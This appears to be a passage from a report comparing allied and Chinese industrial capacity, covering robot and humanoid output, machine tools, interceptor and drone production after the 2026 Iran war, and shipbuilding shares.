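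The allies have a larger share of the robot market when robots are counted by who makes them rather than where they are installed. Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China, or 55%, and foreign companies supplied the other 159,000. Sales by the foreign companies grew 27%, compared with 15% for the Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Outside China, Japanese and European brands such as Fanuc, Yaskawa and ABB dominate. If Chinese companies had exported no robots, non-Chinese companies would have supplied about two-thirds of the world's new robots. The actual share is lower because China does export robots, and those exports are growing. They came to 11.32 billion yuan (about $1.7 billion) in the first quarter of 2026 and went to 148 countries, according to customs data cited by the Shanghai Stock Exchange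 (2026), though the customs category may include more than factory robots.

However, Fanuc, Yaskawa and ABB all have plants in China, and the federation counts the robot arms they make there as foreign. A war or trade embargo would probably cut allied countries off from that output.

South Korea has the most automated factories of any large manufacturing country, with 1,220 robots for every 10,000 employees. The Robot Report gives 449 for Germany, 446 for Japan and 166 for China, with the United States in eighth place. The International Federation of Robotics had earlier reported 470 for China in 2023. China has added robots every year, so the drop must come from a much higher count of factory workers. South Korea also has engineers with long experience of fitting robots into car and electronics plants, which may be as useful to an ally as the robots themselves.

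The United States buys many robots but makes few. General Motors installed the first industrial robot at a New Jersey plant in 1961, yet no American company now makes factory arms on the scale of Fanuc or ABB. Some foreign companies assemble arms in the United States, as ABB does in Michigan. Boston Dynamics, which builds the Atlas humanoid in Massachusetts, has been majority-owned by South Korea's Hyundai since 2021. Hyundai has announced an American factory that would make 30,000 robots a year, which would increase US supply considerably if the company builds it.

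### Humanoid output in 2026

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by roughly a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 worldwide from one research firm and more than 22,000 from another, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). The head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000, or 97% of the world total, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The estimates probably differ because these organizations define humanoids differently and rely on what manufacturers tell them. All of them report that output has risen several times over in a year.

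The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments from July to September 2026, which brought its total for the year past 38,000. Shipments for all of 2025 were about 13,000, according to TechNode (2026). The five largest makers in the third quarter were all Chinese. The unit figures in the table are Counterpoint's market shares, as given by Modern Robotics, multiplied by 16,000.

| Maker | Share, July–September 2026 | Approximate units | Typical customers |
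|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 28.8% | 4,600 | Theme parks, guided tours, factory trials |
| Unitree | 26.1% | 4,200 | Laboratories, schools, entertainment |
| UBTech | 19.8% | 3,200 | Car and electronics plants, reception desks |
| Booster Robotics | 5.3% | 850 | Developers, robot competitions |
| Galbot | 5.0% | 800 | Shops and pharmacies |

That leaves about 2,400 for all other companies in the world combined, including many smaller Chinese ones. Tesla and Figure each shipped at most a few hundred robots in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had spoken of making at least 5,000 that year.

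Chinese companies' targets should also be distinguished from their deliveries. UBTech raised its 2026 target to 5,000 humanoids, but its half-year accounts show that it had sold 921 full-size ones by the end of June. Counterpoint's figure for UBTech's third-quarter market share would put the company close to its target by September, though Counterpoint may be counting models that UBTech's own figure excludes. IDC (2026) expected several companies to be able to make tens of thousands of humanoids a year by 2026, which is well above what any of them has delivered.

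Manufacturing took 13% of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year, or about 2,900 robots, according to Counterpoint Research, while entertainment, research and the collection of training data together took more than 60%. Factories install roughly 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in six months, about a hundred times as many. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reported that AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September. An AgiBot executive said that more than 1,000 of the company's robots were working in Chinese factories. Growth in the third quarter came mostly from parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

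The industry could still be useful in a later industrial expansion. Building show robots gives suppliers orders for motors and gears, and the same production lines can make factory robots once the control models are good enough. China is gaining this manufacturing experience years before anyone else. But the funding may run out before the models are ready, since investment in Chinese humanoid companies fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October.

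### KUKA, ABB and Chinese control over supply

Midea, a Chinese appliance company, bought about 95% of Germany's KUKA, one of Europe's best-known robot makers, in 2016 and 2017 and took over the rest in 2022. KUKA still designs and builds robots in Bavaria, so the skills and machines are on allied soil, but a Chinese owner decides where it invests. In a crisis the German government could perhaps take control of the German plants, but that would be slow and legally messy, and Midea would keep KUKA's factories in China.

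The Swiss company ABB agreed in October 2025 to sell its robot business to Japan's SoftBank for $5.375 billion. SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd’s Robotics Business* (2025) said the sale needed approval in the EU, China and the United States and should close in mid-to-late 2026. The business had about 7,000 employees and revenue of $2.3 billion in 2024, according to Verdict.

SoftBank's purchase of ABB's robotics business has not gone through. EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026) reported that on 4 November 2026 China's office for reviewing foreign investment barred SoftBank from buying the part of the business in China. ABB and SoftBank said they were still talking, but did not explain what the order meant for the rest of the sale. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials planned to block the whole sale. China could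 obstruct a deal between a Swiss seller and a Japanese buyer because so much of the business is in China.

Export controls may give China more direct leverage. From 29 December 2026, Chinese companies will need licences to export certain legged robots and related items, which the commerce ministry says have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal (Xinhua, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*, 2026). The weight thresholds range from 65 to 80 kg, so small humanoids are exempt, but the rules also cover complete joints and robot software (Modern Robotics, *China to require export licences for big legged robots*, 2026). Whether a robot needs a licence also depends on its speed and communications equipment (EconoTimes, *China Will Require Export Licenses for Certain Legged Robots Dec. 29*, 2026). Unitree's shares fell after the announcement (Stan,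 *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*, 2026).

China says it will grant licences for exports that meet its rules, but an American humanoid maker that buys Chinese joints would now need a Chinese official to approve each order. Losing that supply would immediately raise the maker's costs, perhaps towards the $131,000 in Morgan Stanley's estimate, and force it to redesign the robot around parts from allied countries. Even joints made outside China usually contain Chinese rare-earth magnets.

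### Whether allied makers could multiply output

Allied robot makers probably have some spare capacity, though the evidence is indirect. Fanuc, the largest Japanese maker, expanded in the late 2010s to a planned capacity of about 11,000 robots a month. It made its 500,000th robot in late 2017 and its millionth in mid-2023, an average of around 88,000 a year, or two-thirds of that capacity. If the other makers are similar, existing plants could raise output by up to half. Weak sales at home are also a sign of spare capacity, but allied makers sold about 34,000 more robots in China in 2025, which exceeded the combined fall in Japan and the EU. Their order books may therefore be fuller than home sales alone would indicate.

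China is the allied makers' largest single market. If they stopped selling there, their plants outside China that now supply Chinese customers would have spare capacity for other buyers. The 159,000 foreign-brand robots installed in China in 2025 were more than four times the number installed in the United States. Nobody has published how many of them came from plants outside China, so the spare capacity could be much smaller than that figure. The makers would also lose a great deal of revenue just when governments wanted them to expand.

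Past growth is the best guide to how much output new plants could add. World robot installations rose from about 178,000 in 2013 to 381,000 in 2017, when Chinese brands made only about a tenth of the total. Japanese and European companies therefore roughly doubled their output in four years of ordinary commercial demand. By 2017, joint gears were so scarce that some customers waited months for them. With firm government orders and early investment in gears, doubling output in two or three years looks realistic.

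A tenfold rise would take more than good commercial growth. The International Federation of Robotics expects world installations to grow about 8% a year from 2025, reaching 806,000 in 2029, and no manager would build ten times the capacity on that forecast. Money is a smaller problem. According to the federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), all the industrial robots installed in a year cost $16.7 billion. That is well under 1% of American manufacturing value added, so governments could afford to pay for idle capacity if they decided they needed it.

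Robot installation has been faster in China, where the stock of factory robots doubled from 1 million to 2 million between 2021 and 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Allied companies built a large part of that stock, so its growth is also evidence that they can meet demand from a large, steady customer.

Machine tools are in some ways more important than robots. A machine tool cuts or grinds metal to an exact shape, and factories use machine tools to make gears, engines, weapons and other machine tools. China produces more of them by value than any other country. Germany and Japan come next, and they lead in the most accurate machines and in the electronic controllers that guide them, which are supplied mainly by Fanuc and Siemens. Chinese factories still import many of the best machines. The United States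 has some good makers, such as Haas in California, but relies heavily on imports.

Orders for Japanese machine tools fell from 1.59 trillion yen in 2007 to 412 billion in 2009, then more than tripled to 1.33 trillion by 2011. The industry can recover quickly when it already has the buildings and skilled workers. But growth beyond the old peak was slow, and orders in the record year of 2018 were only 14% above those in 2007. Orders in 2025 were about a tenth below that record, which suggests only modest spare capacity.

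During the Second World War, when the government bought everything the industry made, American machine tool output rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942, doubling roughly every 13 months. That is close to the doubling times in Epoch AI's study of robot production. But those tools were simpler than today's, and the expansion drew on the world's largest industrial workforce after a decade of depression. Today's allies have full employment and ageing workers. AI could write the programs that run new machines and help train the people who build them, but someone would still have to scrape and align the slides of a precision grinder by hand.

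### Humanoids or redesigned factories

Humanoid robot output may be the wrong thing to compare. In *Toward deep automation*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that humanoids are costly, clumsy, slow and of little use in mass production. Simple machines that are not usually called robots already make most of the movements in a modern factory. Drexler thinks AI would contribute most by quickly designing such machines for each new product.

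Drexler gives the example of a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A company could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots that each make the whole product. Or it could build a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each perform one motion and pass the product on. If a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as much for the same money.

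Drexler's two ratios are illustrative, and the comparison leaves out reliability. If each of 1,000 devices in a chain worked 99.99% of the time and any fault stopped the chain, it would run about 90% of the time (0.9999^1000). At 99.9%, it would run only 37% of the time. To limit this problem, engineers put small stores of unfinished parts between groups of machines, which adds cost but keeps most of the advantage. The design work is harder to pay for because every device must suit one product. Drexler expects AI to remove much of that cost.

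He cites one early case from China. The maker of a chess-playing robot told the BBC that its arm was so expensive to produce that the robot would have sold for around $40,000, and that using AI for engineering work had cut the cost to $1,000. This is a company's claim about a toy, but it suggests that better design can sometimes make an expensive part much cheaper.

Drexler's argument is strongest for goods that factories make by the million, such as motors, batteries and perhaps small drones. If his chain finished one product a second, it would make the 500 missiles in the earlier example in just over eight minutes and then stand idle for the rest of the year. Shipyards and builders of power stations make even fewer copies of each product, and their work moves around a large site. A flexible robot that can use ordinary tools would be worth much more there, and Drexler partly accepts this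 by giving humanoids a role in places designed for people. Humanoids could also fill empty jobs in an existing plant without anyone rebuilding it, which matters if a country has only a year or two to expand.

If he is right, the allies are in a better position in mass production, because the ability to build special-purpose machinery would matter more and China's lead in humanoids would matter less. Japan, Germany, Italy, South Korea and Taiwan are all good at building such machinery, and American AI could supply the designs. But China also builds it, in larger quantities and usually at lower prices, and its engineers can design it with the help of models nearly as good as the American ones.

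## Missiles, interceptors and drones

Interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles, are far from mass-produced. Plants make them only in the hundreds, from parts that often have only one approved supplier. In 2026 the United States, which leads the world in AI, fired a large part of its interceptors in 39 days of war against Iran, and it will need years to replace them.

### The steps in making an interceptor

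The newest interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system, the PAC-3 MSE, costs about $4 million and destroys a missile by flying straight into it. Lockheed Martin assembles it in Camden, Arkansas. The company delivered 620 in 2025, or 1.7 a day, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026).

The seeker is a small radar in the nose that steers the interceptor during the last seconds of flight. Boeing makes all of them at one plant in Huntsville, Alabama, and delivered 650 to 700 in 2025. If Lockheed had doubled its assembly staff that year, it could have raised output by at most 13% before running out of seekers. In *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (2026), Mark Cancian and Chris Park of CSIS put the interceptor's surge rate much higher, at 2,000 a year with existing tooling and facilities. Boeing delivered only about a third that many seekers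 in 2025, so the supply chain as a whole could not have supported that rate.

To make a rocket motor, workers mix an oxidiser, powdered aluminium and a rubbery binder into a thick paste, pour it into a case and heat it until it sets. A crack in the finished propellant can make it burn too fast and burst the case, so technicians X-ray motors and fire samples on a test stand. The motor has a lead time of 30 months, compared with 24 for the whole missile. Curing the propellant usually takes days or weeks, so most of the 30 months must be spent waiting for materials, parts and earlier orders, although FPRI attributes the long lead time partly to curing. The supplier, L3Harris's Aerojet Rocketdyne, also makes motors for three other important missile programmes.

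The PAC-3 MSE relies on the force of the collision, so explosives matter less for it than for older Patriot interceptors and cruise missiles, which carry large warheads. The United States makes nearly all its main military explosives at one plant in Tennessee, and for years it had only one domestic source of the oxidiser in rocket propellant. Safety rules require wide gaps between buildings that hold explosives, so a manager can't simply add equipment in the existing space.

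A new supplier also has to qualify, which means proving that its part will work after years in storage, rough transport and extreme heat or cold. Qualification usually takes several years. Engineers can simulate a new motor in an afternoon, but the armed forces will still want physical tests of vibration, cold and firing.

| Step | Where AI can save time | What takes time anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker | Circuit design, radar software, analysis of test data | Output of one specialised plant |
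| Rocket motor | Propellant and case design, reading X-rays | Mixing and casting equipment, chemicals, curing |
| Explosives | Search for new compounds | Few plants, safe distances between buildings |
| Testing and qualification | Simulations that reduce the number of tests | Physical trials and official approval |
| Final assembly | Scheduling, instructions for workers, inspection | Trained staff and parts from every earlier step |

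The wait for a missile begins well before production, as Cancian and Park show with the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile. For missiles in the 2027 budget, the Pentagon needs about six months to sign a contract. The first missile arrives 36 months after that, and the last arrives 11 months later. If AI did all the contract work instantly, the total would fall from about 53 months to 47. The 36 months between contract and first delivery offer more room for improvement because they include time in the queue behind other customers, but shortening that queue requires fewer orders or more output.

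### AI-aided design and manufacture

By one account, a cruise missile from two American companies, Divergent and CoAspire, went from concept to flight-tested hardware in 16 weeks. Divergent's software works out the shape of a part from the loads it must carry. The company then prints the part in metal, and robots join the parts without product-specific fixtures.

Even if the account is right, the 16 weeks produced only a prototype. The Pentagon still expects 34 months between a contract and the first delivery of the Tomahawk, the US Navy's main long-range cruise missile, although it has been in service since the 1980s and none of that time goes to design. Divergent's method could help more with tooling, because a factory that needs no special fixtures can switch products quickly. Its output would then depend largely on how many metal printers it had, and printing is slow compared with casting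 or stamping.

The Low-Cost Containerized Missiles programme will be a better test of whether a new design can raise output as much as many new factories would. CoAspire, Anduril and two other companies are to deliver 10,000 cruise missiles between 2027 and 2029, an average of more than 3,300 a year, compared with a Tomahawk output of under 200. The companies signed their agreements in May 2026, and Anduril should deliver its first 1,000 missiles in 2027, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*.

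AI's share of the credit would still be hard to determine. Anduril says its missile needs half as many parts as comparable weapons and 95% fewer tools, but engineers can achieve such reductions without AI by accepting a simpler weapon and buying commercial components. The new missiles also carry less or do less than a Tomahawk. Early prices can be well above the target. The Navy wants a fast air-launched missile for $300,000, but it paid the start-up Castelion $23.4 million for 50 pre-production prototypes, or $468,000 each.

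Software can also reduce the number of interceptors a battery needs. Suppose a battery fires four interceptors at every incoming missile, and each has a 70% chance of hitting. If the shots are independent, fewer than 1% of missiles get through (0.3⁴). With only two shots, each would need a 91% chance of hitting to give the same protection. Software that achieved this would double the number of missiles an existing stock could stop. Better rules on when to fire could save even more, at least against drones. FPRI reports that Ukrainian advisers in the Gulf were shocked to see batteries fire eight interceptors at one Iranian drone.

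### What the war on Iran used up

The size of American missile stocks is secret, so CSIS estimated it from budget documents and public reports. The table takes CSIS's estimates of missile use from *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026), and production figures and dates from Cancian and Park. The Tomahawk stock figure comes from TWZ's *Severity of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed in New Report*. THAAD is a larger system than Patriot and intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes.

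| | Stock before the war | Used in 39 days | Recent yearly output | Planned yearly capacity | Stock back to prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptors | about 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | about 650 | 2,000 | mid-2029 or later |
| THAAD interceptors | about 360 | 190–290 | 96 | 400 | end of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | about 3,100 | more than 1,000 | under 200 | more than 1,000 | late 2030 |

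The United States receives only about half of the Patriot interceptors that Lockheed makes, or roughly 325 a year. At that rate, it would need 3.3 to 4.4 years to replace those it fired in the 39 days. For their dates, Cancian and Park also assume that Congress pays for the very large orders in the 2027 budget request.

Fighting resumed after the April ceasefire and reduced the stocks further. By late July the United States had used about 65% of its Patriot interceptors and had fewer than 1,000 left, according to the CSIS estimate in Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026). The same estimate put the remaining THAAD interceptors at 234 to 278, but the earlier figures, with 190 to 290 of 360 used by April, would leave at most 170 before any new deliveries. Later estimates seem to start from a larger stock. The Council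 on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) gives 452. The THAAD numbers are therefore much less certain than the Patriot ones.

CSIS published another update on 10 November 2026. According to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026), CSIS estimated that the United States had so far used two-thirds of its Patriot stock, around half of its THAAD stock and about a third of its Tomahawks and JASSMs. CSIS concluded that the United States had enough munitions to fight Iran again but that "against China, there is great concern".

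Cheaper weapons remain plentiful, but most have ranges under 300 miles. A 1,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, while a JASSM cruise missile with the same payload costs $2.6 million. The aircraft carrying the bomb has to fly much closer to its target, which is dangerous while the enemy's air defences still work. AI can find targets for both weapons, but it can't extend the bomb's range to match the missile's.

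The Trump administration has at various times denied that there is a shortage, blamed President Biden for giving too many weapons to Ukraine, and promised that manufacturers would soon speed up. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that replacing the weapons would take "months and years", depending on the type. The government's actions suggest that there is a shortage. The Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and in August it gave companies three weeks to propose faster deliveries. President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in July because of a lack of interceptors.

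Aid to Ukraine caused some, but not most, of the Patriot shortage. Ukraine has received about 600 Patriot interceptors since 2022, and CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* notes that some of them were new or came from Europe, so they didn't reduce American stocks. The war on Iran had used more than 1,500 by August. The stock was already low before that war, and FPRI puts it at a quarter of the Pentagon's minimum requirement in July 2025. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* reports that General Randy George, then head of the Army, expected the shortage to last into 2030.

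### Small orders and slow factories

The United States had ordered very few missiles, so the shortage does not prove that it lacks the industry to make more. Over the past decade it bought an average of 225 Patriot interceptors and 86 Tomahawks a year. After the Cold War the Pentagon encouraged defence companies to merge, and the number of large contractors fell from 51 to five. Those that remained built plants for steady peacetime output because nobody would pay for idle machines. Ships and aircraft also tend to get funding ahead of missiles, which sit in storage until they are used.

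The Air Force bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade. American forces used more than 1,100 of them against Iran, about as many as the Tomahawks they fired, but deliveries from past orders should restore the JASSM stock within about a year. *Ukraine, the US Defense Industrial Base*, a National Defense University article, similarly found that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, output of four munitions rose most for those the armed forces already had on contract, even though the government found money quickly after the invasion.

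The war on Iran fits the complement version of the claim about AI and industry, since more missiles would have made Maven's target lists more valuable. It is weaker evidence for the dominance version, because a government that had placed steady munitions orders for ten years would have entered the war with the same AI and much larger stocks.

A war with China would put far greater demands on those stocks. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's armed forces estimated that China had about 2,700 short-, medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles. Firing two interceptors at each would take 5,400, more than four times the number of Patriot and THAAD interceptors that the United States had left in July. The comparison is crude, because China would aim many of its missiles at Taiwan, which has its own air defences, and American ships carry a different type of interceptor. Commanders could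 also leave some targets undefended.

Stock levels are only one factor in whether such a war begins or who wins it. Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?* argues that the Pentagon's requirements are rough estimates and that four other uncertainties matter more, including who strikes first and how well. Cancian and Park add that China has not fought a war since 1979 and has just watched American forces perform skilfully, and that both may deter it while the stocks recover.

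### Whether American output is rising

Orders are now much larger. The Pentagon asked for 3,203 Patriot interceptors in the 2027 budget, up from 341 the year before, and for 857 THAAD interceptors, up from 37. In July 2026 Lockheed received a contract worth up to $58.6 billion to triple its Patriot output by 2030, and in August RTX received $22.9 billion for Tomahawks. Boeing has agreed to triple its production of seekers.

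If Lockheed increases annual production from 620 interceptors in 2025 to 2,000 in 2030, its output will double about every three years. That is much slower than the doubling every 10 to 16 months that Epoch AI's study of past surges implies for robots, even though Lockheed has urgent demand, generous funding and access to the best AI available. At 2,000 a year, Lockheed would need almost seven years to make the 13,773 interceptors the Army wants in total, even if allies got none.

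CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* is more encouraging. It found in July 2026 that about 10,000 new companies had entered the defence market in two years and that munitions contracts had risen in value by 330% since 2010. Companies without a traditional defence business received more than $120 billion in contracts in 2025. "The trends are moving in the right direction," its co-author Jerry McGinn said in Peck's *US industrial base is becoming stronger for wartime production, study finds* (2026).

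Most of those measures, however, count money and companies rather than missiles produced. Many of the new firms may never make a weapon, and higher spending can partly reflect higher prices. The study found that the main munitions still take 25 to 51 months to manufacture. Investment is a better early sign of rising output. Companies that had signed agreements with the Pentagon increased their spending on plant and equipment by 31% in a year, according to CSIS's August study, although the total includes the civilian businesses of Boeing, RTX and Honeywell.

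Northrop Grumman and L3Harris dominate American production of solid rocket motors, but several new companies have entered the market. Anduril opened a plant in Mississippi in 2025 and expects to be making up to 6,000 small motors a year by the end of 2026. CSIS warns that many of the newcomers haven't shown they can move from prototypes to large batches, according to isstracker.pl's *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck*. Space companies used to provide steady work for solid motor plants, but most new commercial rockets burn liquid fuel.

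Money could become a problem again, because 92% of the Patriot interceptors in the 2027 request depend on a separate spending bill that may not pass. Even with the money, the United States would need about 3.5 to 6 years to build the stocks its defence strategy calls for, according to *Arsenal of Procrastination* (2026), a report from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America. The time needed depends mainly on how fast companies can expand.

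It may be quicker to change what the factories make. The Army wants an interceptor that costs under $1 million. It has divided the weapon into sections and is acquiring the intellectual property rights, partly so that one supplier can't hold up production. Lockheed has proposed a simpler Patriot interceptor at less than half the present price. Munitions costing under $600,000 made up about 49% of the units in the 2027 request and should exceed 70% by 2031. AI could be valuable in helping to design such weapons, as long as the new designs don't need the same scarce seekers and motors.

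### Drones

Small drones are much closer to mass production. Ukraine's government counted about 2.2 million made in the country in 2024, and it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. A pilot flies each one by video link and usually crashes it into a target. Basic models cost a few hundred dollars, and hundreds of Ukrainian workshops can assemble them from motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards that hobbyists also use.

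Most of those parts came from China. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 drones that it said used only components made in Ukraine, which was unusual enough to make the news. Chinese officials have tightened controls on drone parts several times since 2023, but traders have kept supplying the parts, often at higher prices. Ukraine's output therefore shows how fast a country can expand drone assembly, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast a country could replace Chinese factories.

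American drone makers also depend on Chinese parts. When China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest of them, in October 2024, the company had to ration batteries to one per drone while it looked for another supplier. China is in a far stronger position because its own company DJI makes most of the world's civilian drones, and the suppliers around DJI could switch to military orders using parts made nearby.

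The Pentagon's first attempt to catch up was Replicator, a programme announced in August 2023. It aimed to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to counter China's advantage in numbers. By the deadline it had fielded hundreds. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some of the systems were unreliable, expensive or slow to manufacture, and that officials had trouble finding software that could control large groups of drones from different makers. The United States leads in AI, but good models do not by themselves produce tested software for a particular radio, aircraft and chain of command.

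Its successor, Drone Dominance, has $1.1 billion to buy about 340,000 small drones by the end of 2027, or roughly $3,200 each. It began with a contest for about $150 million of orders in March 2026, a seventh of the budget. Ukraine planned to buy 13 times the programme's target in 2025 alone. The 340,000 drones would last 17 days if 20,000 were used each day, which is near the low end of what Ferguson had in mind for the war on Iran. The Army has a separate goal of at least a million drones within two to three years, although in late 2025 it was buying only about 50,000 a year.

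The number of drones alone can mislead, because a drone that flies 20 km is of little use across the Pacific unless someone has moved it close to the fighting first. The LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone, flies about 500 miles (800 km) and costs $55,000. Its makers developed it from concept to working system in 18 months, and American forces first used it in combat against Iran. The Air Force could buy 47 LUCAS drones for the price of one JASSM cruise missile, but each drone is slower and easier to shoot down, and carries a much smaller warhead.

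Cheap drones have also changed the cost of air defence. A $4 million Patriot interceptor costs 114 times as much as the $35,000 Iranian drone it shoots down. The Army has bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones, which were tested in Ukraine and cost less than $10,000 each. Using Merops against drones can save Patriots for targets that nothing else can stop. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles, so Merops can't replace Patriots entirely.

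### Allied missiles and drones

CSIS's *Reindustrialization and Great Power Competition* argues that Washington should test how much allied capacity it could mobilise in a crisis. Allied production of Patriot interceptors is small so far. Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries makes PAC-3 interceptors under licence (co-production). Reuters reported in 2024 that the company made about 30 a year and could perhaps make 60, but that a shortage of Boeing's seekers was preventing the increase. At 60 a year, Japan would need 18 to 24 years to replace the interceptors the United States fired in 39 days. Japan relaxed its export rules in December 2023 so that it could send finished interceptors to the United States, which was politically important regardless of how many it sends.

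Japan matters more for the SM-3 Block IIA, a naval interceptor that it developed jointly with the United States. Japanese factories make some of its rocket motors and other major parts, so American output depends directly on them. The Pentagon asked for 136 of these interceptors in the 2027 budget.

Germany may produce more Patriot interceptors. On 15 September 2026 the German and American defence ministers announced an agreement that would let German plants make scarce American munitions when American companies have too many orders. Sprenger (2026), in *Germany, US to expand shared production of Patriot interceptors, strike missiles*, reports that the European company MBDA already makes the older PAC-2 interceptor in Germany and was due to start making the PAC-3 MSE at Schrobenhausen later in the year. A group of European countries ordered up to 1,000 PAC-2s in 2024. Officials are also considering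 which Tomahawk parts Germany could supply.

A German assembly line would ease the load on Lockheed's plant in Camden, but the supply of seekers and motors limits output more than assembly does. If the new line uses seekers from Huntsville and motors from L3Harris, every interceptor it finishes will take parts that Lockheed could have used. The agreement would raise total output much more if German companies also qualified as a second source for those parts, which would take years. Building more of the older interceptor would add to supply sooner, because it uses a different seeker and motor.

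South Korea offers a separate supply chain. Its Cheongung-II system shoots down aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles with interceptors that Korean companies design and build. Press reports put the price of each interceptor at a little over $1 million. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Iraq have signed contracts for the system worth a total of about $9.5 billion. Every buyer that chooses the Korean system leaves more Patriots for others. However, Patriot launchers can't fire its interceptors, and South Korea would want to keep many of them in a crisis because North Korea has a large missile force.

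European companies can expand production of simple products quickly. Germany's Rheinmetall could make about 70,000 large artillery shells a year before Russia's invasion in 2022 and about 700,000 two to three years later, partly because it bought a Spanish manufacturer. American output rose from about 14,000 a month to 40,000, or 480,000 a year, which is less than Rheinmetall alone could make. Missile production has expanded more slowly. MBDA planned to cut the time from order to delivery for its Aster interceptor from 42 months to 18 by 2026.

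For now, the allies add more to demand for American missiles than to supply. Foreign buyers funded 94% of a $4.76 billion Patriot contract in April 2026. FPRI counts more than 4,300 Patriot rounds on order for foreign buyers, although Cancian and Park count only about 2,600 purchased since 2020. Japan is waiting for 400 Tomahawks, which may arrive late because the Pentagon wants to refill its own stocks. But foreign orders help pay for new American plants, and a larger plant can supply either the United States or its allies in a war.

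Allies could produce drones in useful numbers sooner. Ukraine has the most production experience outside China and tests new designs in combat every week. Taiwan made only about 10,000 drones in 2024, but its government wants to reach 180,000 a year by 2028, and its electronics companies could supply chips, cameras and motors without buying from China. In a war with China, though, Taiwan would need most of those drones for its own defence, and a blockade could stop it from exporting the rest.

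## Shipbuilding in South Korea, Japan and the United States

Allied factories still add little to the supply of American missiles, but South Korea and Japan have shipbuilding capacity that the United States lacks. Together they completed almost 42% of the world's merchant tonnage in 2025, while American yards have built about 0.1% in recent years. The table gives shares of gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, from the Japan Ship Exporters’ Association's *Current Status of Japan Shipbuilding Industry*.

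| | Completed in 2025 | Ordered in 2025 | On order at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 52.6% | 66.0% | 65.1% |
| South Korea | 27.6% | 19.6% | 20.3% |
| Japan | 14.0% | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| Europe | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| All others, including the United States | 3.0% | 2.1% | 3.8% |

Of the 66 American shipyards that DredgeWire counts, only eight specialise in new ships and 47 do only repairs.

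China's lead in ship orders is growing. It took 72% of world orders in the first half of 2026 and South Korea took 19%, according to PortNews' *China takes 72% of first-half shipbuilding orders, South Korea 19%* (2026). The report's growth rates imply that China's share was about 56% a year earlier. These shares are in compensated gross tonnage, which adjusts a ship's volume for the work it takes to build.

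Japanese yards have almost no free berths until the end of 2029, and South Korea's order book equals more than three years of its 2025 output, so an urgent American order would have to displace a commercial one. Japan's government wants to raise capacity to 18 million gross tons by 2035, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *China maintains shipbuilding dominance as rivals pursue strategic shifts*. Japan completed 10.1 million gross tons in 2025, so reaching that output would take growth of about 6% a year, far slower than the yearly doubling estimated for automated industry.

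Merchant tonnage is a poor guide to warship output. A destroyer needs many times more labour per ton than a bulk carrier, because it is packed with cables, pumps, sensors and weapons, while a bulk carrier is mostly empty holds. Bulk carriers make up 73% of the tonnage in Japan's export orders. The United States builds hardly any merchant ships, but it builds nuclear submarines and the world's largest aircraft carriers, which neither South Korea nor Japan has ever built.

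Building merchant ships helps a navy indirectly because it pays for docks, cranes, welders and suppliers. CSIS's *China Dominates the Shipbuilding Industry* found that foreign companies, many of them from allied countries, buy 75% of the ships built at Chinese yards that do both commercial and naval work. Lower prices are one reason. The OECD (2026) found that, for orders from 2020 to 2024, Chinese yards charged nearly 10% less for mid-sized container ships and around 14% less for the largest product tankers.

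### How a yard builds a ship

Workers cut steel plates to shape and weld them into panels, then join the panels into blocks that can weigh hundreds of tonnes. They fit pipes, cable trays and machinery into each block while it is still easy to reach, a job called outfitting. Cranes lower the blocks into a dry dock, where welders join them into a hull. The yard floods the dock to launch the ship, finishes the outfitting at a quay and takes the ship to sea for trials.

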